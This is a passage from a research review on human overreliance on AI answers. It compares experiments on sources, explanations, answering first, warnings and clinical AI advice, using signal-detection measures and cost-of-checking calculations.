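The records don't show whether the answers were right, so we can't tell whether users questioned the wrong ones more often. They also leave out web searches and clicks on links, so some users who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere. "Checking" here means asking the chatbot, which may repeat its mistake.

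Asking the same chatbot again often doesn't help. In the first part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and could then question it again, with suggested prompts such as one asking why it might be wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, all for the better. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people whose chatbot gave them planted false information. The tasks were a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. People whose finished work contained more of the false information tended to skip the task instructions and copy and paste whole sections. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, then accepted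 the false information anyway. People who avoided it tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. These are only correlations, but they suggest that doubt helps little unless it leads people to look at something other than the chatbot.

### Sources and explanations

Developers can make AI outputs easier to check by adding sources or a written explanation. The test for each is whether it helps people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones (discrimination, d′) or only changes how readily they accept outputs (acceptance bias, c).

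The main experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* allows that comparison. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw responses from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each response came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

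| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The first d′ is negative because the researchers kept only questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, and the small gain in d′ could easily be chance. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources again raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

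Even with sources, people were barely better than guessing, mostly because they didn't open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. People who clicked accepted 81.7% of right answers and 63.0% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.57. Those who had sources but didn't click accepted about 75% of both right and wrong answers. This isn't a fair test of clicking, because the people who clicked may have been more careful in general. Still, many people opened a source and accepted a wrong answer, even though these sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and so better than many citations in actual use.

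People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so in this small set a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, and other differences between the questions may explain some of the effect.

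*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with search results as aids to fact-checking in an earlier experiment with 80 crowd workers. The workers relied too much on explanations that were wrong. A two-sided explanation, like the ones Palod and colleagues tested on exam problems, at least gives readers something to weigh against the answer.

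### Two ways to fail at vetting

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a task closer to office work. They checked facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. These included where a study took place and its main finding. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three passages that best matched the answer, chosen by a standard keyword search method, and a third saw an explanation by a language model.

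The paper reports how often each group accepted answers and how often its judgments were correct. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, the acceptance rates for wrong answers (F) and right ones (H) follow from those two figures:

F = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) / 0.60

H = (acceptance − 0.30·F) / 0.70

For the explanation group, acceptance was 86.5% and accuracy 80.8%, so F is 0.357 / 0.60, or 59.5%.

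| What people could see | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 90.9% | 26.3% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 84.1% | 19.3% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 98.1% | 59.5% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

People given explanations accepted three times as many wrong answers as people given passages. Irons and colleagues conclude that explanations lead to inappropriate reliance, and that passages are a good compromise between speed and accuracy. But people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was about the same in all three groups, and the differences are small enough to be chance. The explanations seem to have made people far more willing to accept answers without making them much worse at judging them.

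One reason may be that these explanations contained useful information. The researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, but some of its explanations for wrong answers described why they were incorrect. The instructions also told participants that a different AI would check the answer and judge whether it was correct, so it was natural to follow that judgment. A model that justified every wrong answer would probably have lowered d′.

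Explanations did the most harm on answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a summary of its main finding. For these answers, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article. People who saw only three passages had the opposite problem and rejected more of these answers, perhaps because the passages didn't cover everything in the answer.

The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, from 4.1 out of 7 with the full article to 5.4, although its answers were equally accurate for every group. People trusted all three kinds of supporting information about equally.

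### When checking is worth the time

People who don't open a source may be making a reasonable choice. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain from it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2024) argued that explanations rarely help people catch errors because they rarely make an answer easier to verify. On this account, an explanation is useful if checking the answer with it takes much less effort than doing the task again.

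Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, an uncaught mistake takes 30 minutes to repair later, and doing the task by hand takes 10 minutes. Two explanations each take 3 minutes to check, but checking one exposes 90% of errors and checking the other exposes only 10%. A person who finds an error does the task by hand.

| Choice | Average time spent now | Average cost of uncaught mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
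| Accept without checking | 0 | 20% × 30 = 6.0 min | 6.0 min |
| Do the task by hand | 10 min | 0 | 10.0 min |
| Check with the first explanation | 3 + 18% × 10 = 4.8 min | 2% × 30 = 0.6 min | 5.4 min |
| Check with the second explanation | 3 + 2% × 10 = 3.2 min | 18% × 30 = 5.4 min | 8.6 min |

Without an explanation, accepting every answer takes less effort than redoing every task. An explanation makes checking worthwhile if it lets people quickly see whether the answer is right. For example, people can follow the line through a completed maze and see at once whether it reaches the exit. A fluent paragraph about a drug interaction often doesn't help in this way, because a reader can't tell from the paragraph whether its facts are true. Such an explanation is worse than none if people read it carefully, because reading it takes effort and doesn't make the answer easier to check.

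Checking also becomes less worthwhile as AI improves. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, accepting everything takes up an average of 1.5 minutes per task, while checking with the first explanation takes up 3.6. Checking is then worthwhile only if a mistake wastes more than about 77 minutes. People who check a very accurate system less may therefore be acting sensibly, unless the mistakes are serious or harm somebody else, such as a patient.

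The figures from Irons and colleagues allow a similar comparison. Over 100 judgments, people given passages would spend about 13 minutes longer than those given explanations, accept 12 fewer wrong answers, and reject 10 more right ones. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as losing one minute, the passages are worthwhile when accepting a wrong one is worse than losing about two minutes. This estimate is approximate because the published times cover only correct judgments.

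*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which fits this account. Marcoccia and colleagues' results fit less well. Their participants consulted the AI less when money was at stake, as the account predicts, but still lost money by trusting it. People weigh the tradeoffs based on how accurate they believe the AI is, and a confident answer can mislead them about that.

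### Showing the evidence for each claim

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI's answer into separate claims to make checking easier. The interface matches each claim to evidence in the source papers, marks claims without support, and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. In a test, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written texts about scientific papers, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations.

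With PaperTrail, trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.015), but people changed the text about as much as before. The researchers measured reliance by how similar the edited text was to the draft:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced / words in the longer text)

The calculation ignores common words such as "the". Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

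This measure doesn't show whether people fixed the right things. Someone who changes "increased" to "decreased" in a 100-word draft may correct its only serious mistake and still score 0.99, while someone who polishes the style throughout scores much lower. The score could therefore stay the same whether or not PaperTrail improved discrimination. The experiment shows only that the drop in trust did not lead to more editing.

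Time pressure probably contributed, since using the evidence PaperTrail provided for each claim still took time. The researchers advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each text, and more than half mentioned lack of time as an obstacle. PaperTrail was also slow to respond, and participants rated it less usable than ordinary citations. One participant reported depending on the AI more and checking less because time was short.

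### Asking for the person's own answer first

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until people have given their own. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt people's habit of accepting advice quickly. Biswas and Lin say such designs can curb overreliance but require more effort, while Liu and colleagues warn that they can also cause underreliance.

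Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer can help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, because it gives them something to compare. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44 questions out of 100, and the AI will be wrong on 12 of those, or 27%. On the 56 questions where they agree, it will be wrong on 8, or 14%. A person who checks only the disagreements checks fewer than half the questions and still has a chance to catch 12 of the AI's 20 errors.

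That depends on the person answering before they see the AI's answer. If they see it first, it may sway them, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the AI is right. It also depends on what they do when they disagree. In this example, a person who always kept their own answer would be wrong on 32 of the 44 disagreements, so a disagreement is a better reason to check the AI's answer than to reject it.

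Experiments that ask people to answer before seeing advice suggest that they often keep their first answer. In the hotel-review study by Schemmer and colleagues, most people kept theirs whether the advice was right or wrong. Everyone in that study answered first, so it can't show how much answering first contributed to this. But it does show that answering first doesn't make people good at judging the advice that follows.

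### Warnings and training

Adding a warning takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings on 175 students in a made-up medical task. The students classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased based on whether each picture had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each picture. It was always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light, and right on all the other pictures.

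One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The second column of the table covers pictures with the proportions reversed (60% dark and 40% light), which were just as hard but came with correct advice.

| What people read beforehand | Errors when the AI was right | Errors when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
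|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 7% | 13% | 2.60 | −0.18 |
| "80% correct" | 6% | 20% | 2.40 | −0.36 |
| Nothing | 5% | 29% | 2.20 | −0.55 |

The "20% wrong" warning seems to have made people both stricter and slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. The d′ and c values are rough calculations from the group averages. Vicente and Matute found a significant difference between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group only in the second half of the assisted task. They conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but the difference between the groups given those two messages was not significant.

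The task was also unusually easy to check, since people could see the cells for themselves, which may be why the warning helped. A warning can prompt people to look, but it won't help if they can't judge what they see. In a later experiment in the same paper, people with a warning and AI support still made more errors than people working without AI.

Wrong advice can affect people even after it stops. When the students later worked without the AI, those who had read nothing about its accuracy misclassified 19% of the pictures it had always got wrong, compared with 7% in the "20% wrong" group. This difference was not statistically significant either.

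Other warnings have had mixed results. The icon in Liao and Sundar's health experiment did not lower trust, but having to press a button to check the answer did. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple, permanent disclaimers were effective. In the same work, marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance, but often took extra time and didn't reliably help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

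Experience with a particular system may teach people more than general training. In the trivia tournament, players who saw whether each answer was right got much better at choosing between agents that disagreed. Most overseers don't get feedback that quickly. A doctor may not find out for weeks whether a diagnosis was right, and a person who asks a chatbot about history may never find out.

### When people reject good advice

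Most of these remedies aim to stop people from accepting wrong answers, but people also reject many right ones. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which an AI raised a red alert when it classified a clinician's entry as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed the AI's output in 1,000 of these cases and rated it definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

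Advice can be safe and appropriate without being essential, so ignoring it won't always harm a patient. But a system can't improve care much if clinicians act on its advice only partly or not at all. The trial also found no evidence that the system changed how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that clinicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with AI and 37.2% without it, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. Clinicians seldom abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. The paper also describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a language model made no significant difference to doctors' scores, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than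 they did.

The pattern extends beyond medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. According to Vicente and Matute, the same review found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

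How strict an overseer should be depends on how often the AI is right. In the vetting study by Irons and colleagues, where 70% of the answers were right, people with passages made more correct judgments than people with explanations (83.1% versus 80.8%). If the AI were right 95% of the time and each group still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, people with explanations would do better (95.2% versus 84.0%). In 100 answers, people with passages would accept two fewer wrong ones but refuse 13 more right ones. Passages would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about six and a half times as bad as refusing a right one. That is plausible for a drug dose but not for the location of a wildlife study.
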